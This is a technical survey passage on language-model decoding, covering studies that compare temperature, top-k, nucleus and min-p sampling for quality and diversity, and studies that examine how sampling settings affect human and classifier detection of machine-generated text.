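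Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They defined quality, Q, as the average human rating of a method's texts, and diversity, H, as the entropy of the method's distribution over whole texts. The best method for a task is the one with the highest value of

Q + λH

where λ is the importance of diversity for that task. Translation needs little diversity. Conversation needs more, because "I don't know" is a reasonable reply once but makes a poor chatbot if it comes at every turn.

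### Human ratings across the range of diversity

Zhang and colleagues used the same size of GPT-2 as Holtzman and colleagues. They took 48 prompts, each the first 20 words of a web text, and had the model continue each for exactly 30 tokens. They tested temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and a new method of their own at five settings each, with ten continuations per prompt and setting, nearly 10,000 in all. A pool of 146 paid raters saw five continuations of one prompt at a time and labelled each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

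Raters often disagreed about the labels but agreed more about which of two continuations was better, so the analysis used pairs. A continuation scored +1 against one with a lower label, −1 against one with a higher label and 0 against one with the same label. This gave over 38,000 paired ratings, or about 19,000 distinct comparisons, because each pair was counted once from each side. Agreement was still weak, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were more consistent than individual ratings. Two separate groups of raters who judged the same 150 sets of continuations ranked the methods in the same order.

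Pure sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest quality. At equal entropy, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling got similar ratings over a wide range of entropies. The ratings differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Nucleus sampling therefore has an advantage when a user wants cautious text, but little or none for varied text.

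Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, found no significant gap in quality between the three methods at equal diversity, on either an automatic score or human ratings. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on news articles, gave it the first ten tokens of an article and swept the settings of each method. The automatic score measured the overlap of word sequences with real articles, and the raters judged how likely a sentence was to appear in the news. The study used 602 raters, 25 for each sample, and the analysis kept the 20 who had spent the most time. Combining two methods brought no gain, since the results for top-k at 500 with T = 0.8 were very close to those for top-k at 30 alone. The two studies used different models, genres and questions to raters, any of which could explain why only one found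 an advantage for nucleus sampling at low diversity.

Nadeem and colleagues also found that all three methods lower the entropy of the next token, keep the tokens in the same order of probability, and preserve what the paper calls the slope, the relative size of the gaps between log-probabilities. In the whale example, the gap between "beach" and "shore" is 3.2 times the gap between "shore" and "sand". Temperature multiplies both gaps by the same factor, and truncation leaves both unchanged, so the ratio stays at 3.2.

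They then built samplers that break one property at a time. One adjusted the temperature at every step to reach a fixed entropy. This flattens the probabilities wherever the model is nearly certain, and it produced much worse text. A version that could only sharpen the probabilities matched the standard methods. Adding a little noise that disturbed the slope also made the text worse. But deleting tokens at random did no harm as long as the most probable token always stayed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sampling works by cutting off the tail of improbable tokens, since random deletion removes good and bad tokens alike.

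### The likelihood trap

To test whether quality depends only on how probable the text is, as the overlap between the methods might suggest, Zhang and colleagues had raters judge 100 continuations with widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with the log-probability of the text up to −58.09 and then fell, a decline they call the likelihood trap.

Assuming natural logarithms, a log-probability of −58.09 over 30 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Text of the same length at the human perplexity of 12.4 in the GPT-2 table would have a log-probability of about −76, so raters preferred text somewhat more predictable than human writing. Greedy decoding, with a perplexity of 1.5, would have a log-probability near −12, well inside the trap. For one of the paper's prompts, about the Atlanta Falcons American football team, a sensible continuation about the players has a log-probability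 of −74, while one that repeats the prompt almost word for word has −14. The exact turning point is unreliable because it rests on only 100 texts, but studies of machine translation and image captioning show the same rise and fall.

Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's pure samples were more probable than the turning point. Ordinary sampling therefore rarely produces text in the trap, whereas methods that search for probable text readily do.

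### Temperature applied to the whole text

Temperature sampling normally rescales the next-token probabilities at every step. In physics, temperature applies to complete states. The equivalent for language would be to raise the probability of each whole text to the power 1/T and then rescale across all possible texts, which gives different results from rescaling at each step.

Zhang and colleagues show this with texts of two tokens. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After B, each has a probability of 0.5.

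| Text | Model's probability | T = 0.5 at each step | T = 0.5 on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the rarer token | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A, then the commoner token | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| B, then one token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B, then the other token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With step-by-step temperature, the probability of starting with A stays at 0.5 at every temperature, because A and B are equally likely at that step. With whole-text temperature it rises to 0.58, because the most probable complete text starts with A. Step-by-step temperature cannot reproduce this, even with a different temperature at each step. The gap is widest as T approaches 0, where step-by-step sampling becomes greedy decoding and whole-text sampling always produces the most probable text, the text that beam search tries to find.

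Applying temperature to whole texts directly would require the probability of every possible text. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with selective sampling, a form of rejection sampling. It draws a complete text by pure sampling and keeps it with probability (p/α)^(1/T − 1), where p is the text's probability and α is a ceiling set at the turning point of the likelihood trap. It discards any text more probable than α. At T = 0.5, it keeps a text with a log-probability of −60 about one time in seven and a text at −74 about one time in eight million.

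Raters consistently scored selective sampling below the other methods. Part of the reason may be that its ceiling is the same for every prompt, though it removes almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. Another possible reason is that step-by-step methods favor texts in which each token is probable in its place, which is not the same as favoring texts with a high total probability. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing texts with the same total probability, one from pure sampling and one from another method. Raters clearly preferred the texts written at a step-by-step temperature of 0.7, but the difference was less clear for the other methods. This suggests that choosing token by token improves text in some way other than raising its total probability.

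### Normalization distortion

Truncation has the same two versions. The first rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens at every step. The second discards every text that contains a token that would have been cut, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining texts. The difference between the two results is normalization distortion. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, argue that this distortion, not the choice of which tokens to cut, is the main reason top-k does worse than nucleus sampling.

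Their example uses top-k with k = 2 to add two words to "The cat sat on". The two most probable next words are "the", with a probability of 0.3, and "a", with 0.1. After "the", the top two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. After "a", the top two are "fence" and another word, each with a probability of 0.1.

| Continuation | Model's probability | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled as a whole text |
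|---|---|---|---|
| "the" + its top word | 0.18 | 0.563 | 0.692 |
| "the" + its second word | 0.06 | 0.188 | 0.231 |
| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| "a" + the other word | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.038 |

Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts divides each by the same total, 0.26, which keeps the model's proportions, so the most probable continuation remains 18 times as likely as "a fence". Rescaling at each step makes it only 4.5 times as likely. The top two words after "the" have a combined probability of 0.8, so rescaling multiplies their probabilities by 1.25, but the top two after "a" have a combined probability of only 0.2, so rescaling multiplies theirs by 5. Top-k therefore inflates the probability of texts that pass through positions where the top k tokens hold only a small share of the probability.

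Nucleus sampling limits this effect because the tokens it keeps always have a total probability of at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, no step can multiply a token's probability by more than 1.25. Top-k sampling with k = 3 multiplies it by about 33 in a single step when a hundred tokens are equally likely. Temperature causes distortion too, because its rescaling factor also changes from step to step, which is why the last two columns of the A and B example differ.

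Kempton and Burrell first tuned the settings so that the methods rescaled by about the same amount on average. For each method and setting, they then generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and computed how far step-by-step rescaling had shifted the relative probability of the two texts in a pair. The table gives the median shift as a factor, so 1 would mean no distortion.

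| Top-k | Temperature | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (k = 5) | 74 (T = 0.91) | 11 (p = 0.77) |
| 27 (k = 50) | 11 (T = 0.95) | 2.9 (p = 0.88) |
| 7.5 (k = 150) | 1.6 (T = 0.99) | 1.3 (p = 0.96) |

These temperatures are all close to 1, and the more common 0.7 or 0.8 would cause more distortion. The distortion also leaves a trace of the sampling method in the finished text, which Kempton and Burrell have used for detection.

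Their case against top-k rests on a further experiment with 15-token texts. They measured quality by the text's log-probability under the model and diversity by entropy, and found, as others had, that top-k did worse than nucleus sampling. When they rescaled the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens, both methods improved and the gap between them vanished. The texts had to be short because this procedure draws samples from the unmodified model and keeps only those with no token that the sampling method would exclude. With a nucleus of 0.9, at least a fifth of 15-token samples should pass, but for 100 tokens the guaranteed minimum is about 3 in 100,000.

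The improvement is expected, since Kempton and Burrell prove that whole-text rescaling gives the best possible sum of entropy and log-probability among the texts a method allows. The vanishing gap is more informative, but it doesn't fully displace the older complaint against a fixed k, because fixing k makes the retained probability vary so widely. The two accounts differ over whether the harm comes from the tokens top-k keeps or from the weight it gives them.

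The larger problem is that log-probability is a doubtful measure of quality, as the likelihood trap shows. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result using MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing (higher is better). They generated texts of up to 512 tokens with Pythia, a family of small open models. For the largest model, nucleus sampling at 0.9 scored 0.51 with step-by-step rescaling and 0.11 with whole-text rescaling. Top-k at 100 scored 0.38 and 0.06, respectively. The margins of error were about 0.1 or less for all but one of these scores, and the gaps between the two kinds of rescaling are much larger.

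Whole-text rescaling also made the texts shorter and more repetitive. Inside a loop the model is nearly certain of the next token, so the kept tokens already hold almost all the probability and step-by-step rescaling barely raises it. Varied passages get a much larger boost, so step-by-step rescaling favors them over loops, and removing this distortion makes loops more common again. The Llama 2 experiment may have avoided this problem because a 15-token text has little room for a loop. The Pythia result and the poor ratings for selective sampling make it hard to call the distortion a defect in the text that people read, though it may well explain why top-k and nucleus sampling differ on mathematical measures.

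### Min-p sampling and the dispute over it

Nadeem and colleagues kept temperatures below 1 because higher ones worked badly in practice. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling, a truncation rule meant to make higher temperatures usable. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 when the top token has a probability of 0.5, and 0.002 when the top token has a probability of 0.02.

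Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 tail tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. At T = 2, the top token's probability drops to 0.03 and the tail's rises to 0.97. Nucleus sampling at 0.9, applied after the temperature, then keeps about 9,000 tail tokens. Min-p at 0.05 keeps none of them, because it removes tokens less than 5% as likely as the top token and each tail token is only 0.3% as likely. *Turning Up the Heat*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, reports in its abstract that min-p gives better quality and diversity than other samplers across several model families.

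Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and rejected that conclusion. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer says the project began with a fellow student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came away feeling that all samplers were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

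The original human study compared min-p with nucleus sampling and plain temperature sampling, but the paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It also pooled all conditions into one statistical test, including a condition where nucleus sampling used a threshold of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded that condition and ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a correction for multiple tests. That test compared min-p with plain sampling on quality at T = 3, where almost any truncation should help.

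The reanalysis disproves the claim that min-p won consistently, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. All 12 differences favored min-p, and with 53 raters a small advantage could easily miss the corrected threshold. The study was also a poor test of the idea because its software applied temperature after truncation. In that order, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would have removed the whole tail in the example above before temperature could inflate it.

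Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study that applied temperature first, gave nucleus sampling more sensible thresholds and had raters judge complete stories. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p scored highest in that study only at high temperatures, where every sampler did worse than at lower ones. Someone who wants the best text would therefore lower the temperature and not need min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p.

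Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the samplers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using nine models, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation method. Trying more settings raises the best score by luck alone, so they compared samplers after an equal number of tries. Min-p had no general advantage. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, and in a rerun with the format they recommended, min-p was ahead on 2 of 12 models. Disagreement over high temperatures has continued. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes min-p, top-k and nucleus sampling as extremely sensitive to temperature.

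Small differences between samplers are also hard to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly all truncation rules keep a stretch of tokens from the top of the ranked list, so at any step, one of two such rules keeps every token the other keeps. In the whale example, nucleus sampling at 0.8 keeps one more token, "sand", than top-k at 2. If both use the same random draws, they disagree only when the draw lands on "sand", which happens 18% of the time.

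Such disagreements are almost certain over a long text. With a small Qwen3 model on math problems, min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 had diverged in 94% of cases by 1,024 tokens. But across eight pairs of settings, accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions, with one answer per question and ordinary pairing. AIME 2025, one of the math benchmarks they used, has 30 questions. All their tests ran at T = 1 on questions with short answers, so the results don't show how the samplers compare on stories written at high temperature.

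## Human readers and trained classifiers on GPT-2 text

People rate text from temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling about equally when its diversity is equal, but a classifier can detect differences that readers miss. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019; published at ACL 2020) was the first careful test of how sampling settings affect detection, and it gave people and classifiers the same task. Its accuracy figures are for GPT-2 Large and don't show how detectable text from current models is. The paper also found that a classifier trained on text from one sampling setting can fail on text from another, a problem not limited to GPT-2.

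### How the experiment worked

Ippolito and colleagues generated 250,000 texts with each of three methods: pure sampling, top-k sampling with k = 40, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. They also took 250,000 excerpts of human web text from the same source as GPT-2's training data, so that a classifier could not tell the two apart by genre alone. After discarding texts shorter than 192 tokens, they had 200,000 to 220,000 texts per group for training and about 4,000 for testing. None of the three methods changes the temperature, so the experiment tests only truncation.

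They generated each set twice, once with no prompt and once with a single token of human text as the prompt, and cut the texts to ten lengths from 2 to 192 tokens. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 60 combinations. Each classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts into categories, trained further on texts labeled "human" or "machine". They also tried simpler classifiers, including one that counted how often each token occurred and ignored the order.

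The first human readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They did no better than guessing, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human", although half the texts came from GPT-2. Ippolito and colleagues then recruited 22 university students and walked them through ten examples as a group. The students saw the first 16 tokens of a text, guessed, and revised their guess as more appeared, up to 192 tokens.

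### Top-k text fooled readers and not classifiers

The table gives the results for 192-token texts with a one-token prompt. Half the texts in each comparison were written by humans, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Setting | BERT accuracy | BERT AUROC | Token counts accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 40 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
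| Pure sampling | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Top-k text was the easiest for BERT to detect and the hardest for the students. Ippolito and colleagues attribute this to the different evidence each relies on. Cutting off improbable tokens prevents many of the odd word choices that lead to contradictions and drifting topics, which readers notice. It also makes common words too frequent, which a classifier can detect but readers don't notice.

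BERT separated top-k text from human text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its accuracy was only 0.88 because its cutoff was in the wrong place. On average, it gave texts a 61% probability of being machine-written when only half were. If its scores for human and machine text formed two bell curves of equal width, a better cutoff would have raised its accuracy to about 95%.

The paper describes a general trend in which people get better at detection, and classifiers worse, as more unlikely words become available. The top-k results fit this trend, but the results for nucleus and pure sampling don't. Student accuracy was 0.77 for nucleus sampling and only 0.71 for pure sampling, which allows every unlikely word. BERT's AUROC was lowest for nucleus sampling, not for pure sampling.

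The figures for human readers rest on only 74 to 87 judgments of machine texts at each setting, which were matched with randomly chosen judgments of human texts. The six-point gap between nucleus and pure sampling could easily be chance, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally hard for readers. The 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus sampling is about two and a half standard errors if the judgments were independent, but they weren't entirely, since up to three students judged the same text. Accuracy also varied among students, from 58% to 85% for the ten who judged at least 25 texts, and two randomly chosen students agreed on only 59% of texts.

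The low point for BERT at nucleus sampling matches an earlier result from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019). In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they built Grover, a model that writes news articles, and trained classifiers to tell its articles from real ones at a range of nucleus thresholds. Detection was hardest with a threshold between 0.94 and 0.98 and became easier above or below that range. They argue that purely sampled text moves further from human language as it gets longer, and that heavy truncation makes the lack of improbable words noticeable. A threshold between the two extremes limits both problems.

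Ippolito and colleagues took their threshold of 0.96 from that work, so they tested nucleus sampling close to the point where classifiers do worst. Their top-k setting was much tighter. It kept 40 tokens, while the nucleus at 0.96 held more than 500 on average away from the start of a text. Part of the difference between the two methods' results therefore comes from how much each one cut. They expect nucleus sampling to show the same distortions as top-k at lower thresholds, and mention that some systems already used 0.5, but they did not test a lower threshold.

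Readers did much worse on text from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained readers did no better than chance, and that brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. The students' 71% average across all settings comes from trained readers of GPT-2 text.

### Why top-k text has too many common words

Top-k sampling with k = 40 picks from the 40 most probable words at each step. These change from step to step, so a text can contain more than 40 different words, but top-k still excludes many rare ones. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 at each of 1,000 positions but is never in the top 40. Pure sampling would use it about once, while top-k would never use it. The same applies to many thousands of words, and rescaling shifts their combined probability to more common ones.

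Ippolito and colleagues measured the effect on the first token of each GPT-2 text. Under top-k sampling, the 500 most common tokens made up 80% of these first tokens. In human text, and under nucleus and pure sampling, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. These figures cover only first tokens, so the imbalance over a whole text may be different.

Removing the imbalance would take a much larger k. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2 with an older, specialized story-writing model, having each write 1,000 stories of 150 words at several values of k. The choice of k affected the use of rare words more than the choice of model did. Ippolito and colleagues cite this study for the estimate that k must be about 1,000 before GPT-2 uses rare words as often as people do.

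The imbalance is most extreme when there is no prompt. GPT-2 then starts every text from the same probabilities, so the first token of a top-k text is always one of the same 40. A BERT classifier that saw only two tokens of each text was right about 90% of the time. Flagging every text that opens with one of those 40 tokens would catch all the machine texts, and would also be 90% accurate if a fifth of human texts opened with one of them.

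With one token of human text as the prompt, accuracy on two-token texts fell to about 65%. The 40 candidates for the next token then depend on the prompt, so a classifier needs a different list for each prompt. An unusual prompt also brings unusual words into the top 40. The effect shrinks as the text grows, but at 192 tokens the prompt still lowered accuracy on top-k text by 6%. The prompt made less difference for nucleus sampling, which already chose from an average of 3,075 tokens at the first step without a prompt.

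The token counts in the first table show how much of the signal comes from word frequency alone. A classifier that ignored word order came within nine percentage points of BERT on top-k text but was 20 or more points behind on nucleus and pure samples. BERT must have relied on something besides word frequency on those samples, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, tried to identify the sampling setting from the text. They generated news articles with Grover at five nucleus thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95 and trained classifiers to identify each article's threshold. A classifier that ignored word order was right 56% of the time and one that could use it was right 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With five top-k values from 10 to 50, the two were right 38% and 40%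 of the time. They conclude that settings leave traces mainly in word choice, but their classifiers were small and trained from scratch, so they may have missed patterns that a large pretrained model such as BERT could use.

### Token ranks and the failure of GLTR's method

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) proposed a way to detect machine text without a large classifier. They assumed that most text generators choose mainly from the tokens the model ranks highest. Their tool, GLTR, runs GPT-2 or BERT over a text and colors each word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text should be mostly green and yellow, and human text should contain more red and purple. In a test with 35 students, accuracy at spotting machine text rose from 54% without the colors to 72% with them.

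Gehrmann and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the share of words in each of the four rank groups. They used 50 articles from each of six sources, three machine and three human. The machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k at 40, and Heliograf, a *Washington Post* system that wrote reports on local sports and elections. The human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on sources not seen in training, compared with 0.63 for one based on word counts. Words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as common in human text as in machine text.

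When Ippolito and colleagues applied GLTR's method to their own texts, the AUROC was 0.52 for top-k, 0.56 for nucleus sampling and 0.55 for pure sampling, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to the human texts. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so it may rank the words of a children's book or a scientific abstract lower because those genres were rarer in its training data. GLTR's classifier could then have been detecting genre as well as authorship, an advantage it would lose when the human text also comes from the web.

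GLTR's assumption doesn't hold for pure sampling and barely holds for nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, so an AUROC near 0.5 is unsurprising in both cases.

The result for top-k is much harder to explain. Ippolito and colleagues computed the ranks with the same GPT-2 model that had generated the texts, so no token in a top-k text should rank below 40th. If only 3% of the tokens in human text fall outside the top 100, about one in 350 human texts of 192 tokens would contain no such token, and counting these tokens should separate human texts from top-k texts almost perfectly. Genre cannot explain a score of 0.52. A technical fault might, for example if the scoring program split the text into different tokens from the ones GPT-2 had generated, but Ippolito and colleagues do not discuss this. Using 50 rank groups instead of four raised the AUROC only to 0.76.

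Other evidence suggests that the low score is specific to this test. *DetectGPT* (2023) reports that top-k sampling at 40 and nucleus sampling at 0.96 both made detection easier on average across five models and three collections of text. Its explanation is that truncation raises the average probability of the text under the model, which helps any method based on token probability or rank. So the drop from 0.87 is good evidence that the choice of human text can inflate a detector's score, but weak evidence that token ranks fail on top-k text.

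### Training on one setting and testing on another

In the tests above, Ippolito and colleagues trained and tested each BERT classifier on texts from a single setting. They also tested each classifier on texts from the other settings. The table gives the accuracy in percent on 192-token texts.

| Trained on | Tested on top-k 40 | Tested on nucleus 0.96 | Tested on pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
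| Top-k 40 | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus 0.96 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Pure sampling | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Equal mix of the three | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

The classifier trained on top-k text was 90.1% accurate on text sampled the same way but only 43.8% accurate on pure samples, which is worse than guessing. The human texts were the same in every test set, so the whole drop comes from the machine texts. Those made up about half of each test set, so a 46-point drop in overall accuracy means that the share of machine texts it caught fell by about 90 points, to less than one in ten. It also wrongly flagged between a tenth and a fifth of the human texts, so it was more likely to flag a human text than a pure sample.

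Word frequency is a likely explanation. A classifier trained on top-k text can learn that a shortage of rare words indicates machine writing. Pure samples have no such shortage. They were less predictable than human text in the GPT-2 comparison by Holtzman and colleagues, so this rule would rate them as more human than actual human writing. The classifier trained on pure samples also did poorly on top-k text, scoring 47.8%.

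When the sampling settings are unknown, a negative result from such a detector is hard to interpret. If a teacher runs 30 essays through the classifier trained on top-k text and it flags none, the students may have written them all, or some may have used the same language model with pure sampling.

The classifier trained on nucleus text transferred much better, scoring between 78.4% and 81.3% on all three settings. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that nucleus sampling at 0.96 is a compromise between the other two. Training on an equal mix of all three settings also avoided the worst failures, but its average accuracy was lower than that of training on nucleus text alone (78.4% against 79.6%), as was its lowest accuracy (72.2% against 78.4%). Five repeated runs of the mixed training varied by about one percentage point, so its weaker results on nucleus and pure samples were not due to an unlucky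 run.

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, it also found that detection accuracy depended heavily on the sampling methods used in training and testing, and that training on a range of methods made detection more reliable. Its detector, based on a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, had a detection rate of about 95% on that model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. In 2025, Dubois and colleagues repeated the transfer test with a newer model and 37 settings, and again found that detectors trained on some settings failed badly on text from others.

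## Repeated word sequences as a sign of machine text

The GPT-2 classifiers needed labelled examples, and most did badly when the examples came from the wrong sampling setting. Someone who receives thousands of product reviews has no labelled examples but can compare the reviews with one another. Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. Unlike the n-gram duplication rate, it looks for long word sequences that recur across a collection.

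They assume that machine text makes up a large share of the collection and that nobody has labelled any of it. They consider this closer to the real problem, because one danger of language models is that someone could use them to produce a flood of texts pushing a single opinion, and that person could change the sampling settings or retrain the model.

### How recurring phrases pick out the first suspects

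The method counts super-maximal repeats, which are strings of characters that occur more than once in the collection and are not part of any longer repeated string. If "in the latter part of the" occurs in three documents, then "the latter part" does too, but only the longest string counts. Gallé and colleagues kept strings of at least 20 characters that occurred at least three times. In GPT-2 text these included "I could hardly tell what" and "for long periods of time", which would not stand out in a single document.

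Gallé and colleagues built their test collection from the 100 most viewed books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They had GPT-2 continue the first two sentences of each paragraph. For each prompt, they kept either the real continuation or GPT-2's, cut to 300 characters, or about 50 words. This gave 30,000 to 34,000 documents, half human and half machine. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, each with top-k sampling at k = 10 and nucleus sampling at 0.8.

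The detector works as follows:

1. It finds the super-maximal repeats in the collection and picks 20 of them at random.
2. It labels every document that contains one of the 20 as "machine", which gives about 60 documents.
3. It picks the same number of documents at random and labels them "human".
4. It trains a classifier, a small version of BERT, on the two groups.
5. It repeats the random choices and the training up to 100 times, then ranks all the documents by how many classifiers vote "machine".

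In an easier version, step 3 draws on a small set of texts known to be human.

The labels from step 2 are poor. The table shows every document that contained a recurring phrase when the generator was GPT-2 Large. The two middle columns can be calculated from the total and the percentage.

| Sampling | Documents with a recurring phrase | From GPT-2 | From the books | Share from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
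| Top-k 10 | 7,208 | about 5,140 | about 2,070 | 71.3% |
| Nucleus 0.8 | 4,856 | about 2,800 | about 2,060 | 57.6% |

Since half the collection was machine text, random guessing would give 50%. Under nucleus sampling, the label is barely better than that.

The classifiers were still more accurate than their training labels. When step 3 used known human texts, GPT-2 had written more than 90% of the 5,000 top-ranked documents under top-k sampling and more than 80% under nucleus sampling. The labelling errors probably cancel out over many votes, because the wrongly labelled human documents come from many different books and have little in common, while the GPT-2 documents share patterns that every classifier can learn.

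When no texts are known to be human, half of the "human" group in step 3 is machine text. Under nucleus sampling, the classifiers were therefore trained on one group that was about 58% machine text and another that was 50%. Even so, GPT-2 had written about 70% of a similar number of top-ranked documents. The human passages wrongly ranked in the top 25 included excerpts from *Moby-Dick* and a translation of the *Odyssey*.

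The top 5,000 documents can hold at most a third of the machine texts, so these figures don't measure how well the method finds the rest. Gallé and colleagues also trained a classifier on the top-ranked documents to classify new texts, and it was much less accurate than one trained on true labels.

### Why looser truncation weakens the signal

Two documents share a phrase when the model draws the same sequence of tokens in both. The chance that two independent draws give the same token is the sum of the squared token probabilities. The table gives this chance for the five tokens of the whale example. Its last column assumes the same probabilities at five steps in a row.

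| Setting | Same token at one step | Same five tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.086 |
| Top-k 2 | 0.59 | 0.073 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.015 |
| Pure sampling | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.001 |

Two texts are 20 times as likely to share the phrase under top-k sampling as under pure sampling.

The size of the collection also matters. The 16,000 machine texts form about 128 million pairs, so even rare matches turn up. A tenth as many texts would form about a hundredth as many pairs. Gallé and colleagues acknowledge that using a collection that is half machine text is a limitation, and the signal could be far weaker where machine text is scarce.

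Their results fit this account, since the nucleus text, which had more candidates where many words could plausibly come next, was harder to detect than the top-k text. But both settings are tighter than the k = 40 and p = 0.96 that Ippolito and colleagues used, and the paper reports no precision for looser settings or for pure sampling.

Gallé and colleagues expect a more varied vocabulary to reduce repetition, yet their pure samples had both a more varied vocabulary than the human text and many more super-maximal repeats. The extra repeats may be due to authorship, because any single writer has favorite phrases, and all the machine texts came from one model while the human texts came from 100 books. Gallé and colleagues compare the task to finding one author who wrote half the collection. The method might therefore flag a prolific human reviewer's texts as machine-written.

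### Recurring phrases in later models

Newer models also repeat certain phrases. According to *Antislop* (2025), a Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) measured how often stories open with the same four words. The most common opening accounted for 2.7% to 4.4% of stories in the median model and 22% in the most repetitive.

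*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found the phrase "testament to" in text from different companies' models and suggested that phrases spread between models because companies train them on text that other models wrote. A collection of texts could therefore contain recurring phrases even if several models wrote it.

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared a machine-written and a human-written collection of 8 million words each. The 4-gram duplication rate was 0.31 for the machine text and 0.11 for the human text. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because texts that answer the same prompt tend to share wording.

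*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compares repetition within long stories by GPT models and within human books of similar length. Earlier models repeated unusually long stretches of text, but GPT-5 was close to the human average by this measure. A broader measure, based on repeats of every length, still separated GPT-5's stories from the books.

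### How far apart repeated words lie

Another approach looks at the spacing between repeated words, which can be measured in a single text. In *Ranking Human and LLM Texts Using Locality Statistics*, Wang, Ding and He (2026) adapted a measure of how efficiently a program uses computer memory. It is based on reuse distance, the number of distinct tokens from a token's previous occurrence up to and including the current one. This distance is large when a word returns after a long, varied passage and small when the word is inside a loop.

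The score for a whole text is the normalized data movement distance, or nDMD:

nDMD = (Σ √d + √1 + √2 + … + √A) / N

Here d is the reuse distance of each repeated token, A is the number of distinct tokens and N is the total number of tokens. A token's first occurrence has no earlier occurrence to measure from, so the formula assigns first occurrences the distances 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The sentence "the whale was found by the whale was found on the beach" has 12 tokens, of which 7 are distinct and 5 are repeats. From the first "the" up to the second, there are five distinct tokens ("the", "whale", "was", "found" and "by"), so the distance is 5. The other four repeats have the same distance. The repeats contribute 5 × √5, or 11.18, and the first occurrences contribute 13.48. The score is the total divided by 12, or 2.05. Twelve different words would score 2.44, and "the whale" six times in a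 row would score 1.38.

Unlike word counts, nDMD depends on word order. It is 1.10 for "red red blue blue" and 1.31 for "red blue red blue", though both contain the same words equally often.

Wang, Ding and He tested the measure on the English part of a dataset that Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) describe in *M4*. It has texts by humans and by language models, including ChatGPT, in each of five genres.

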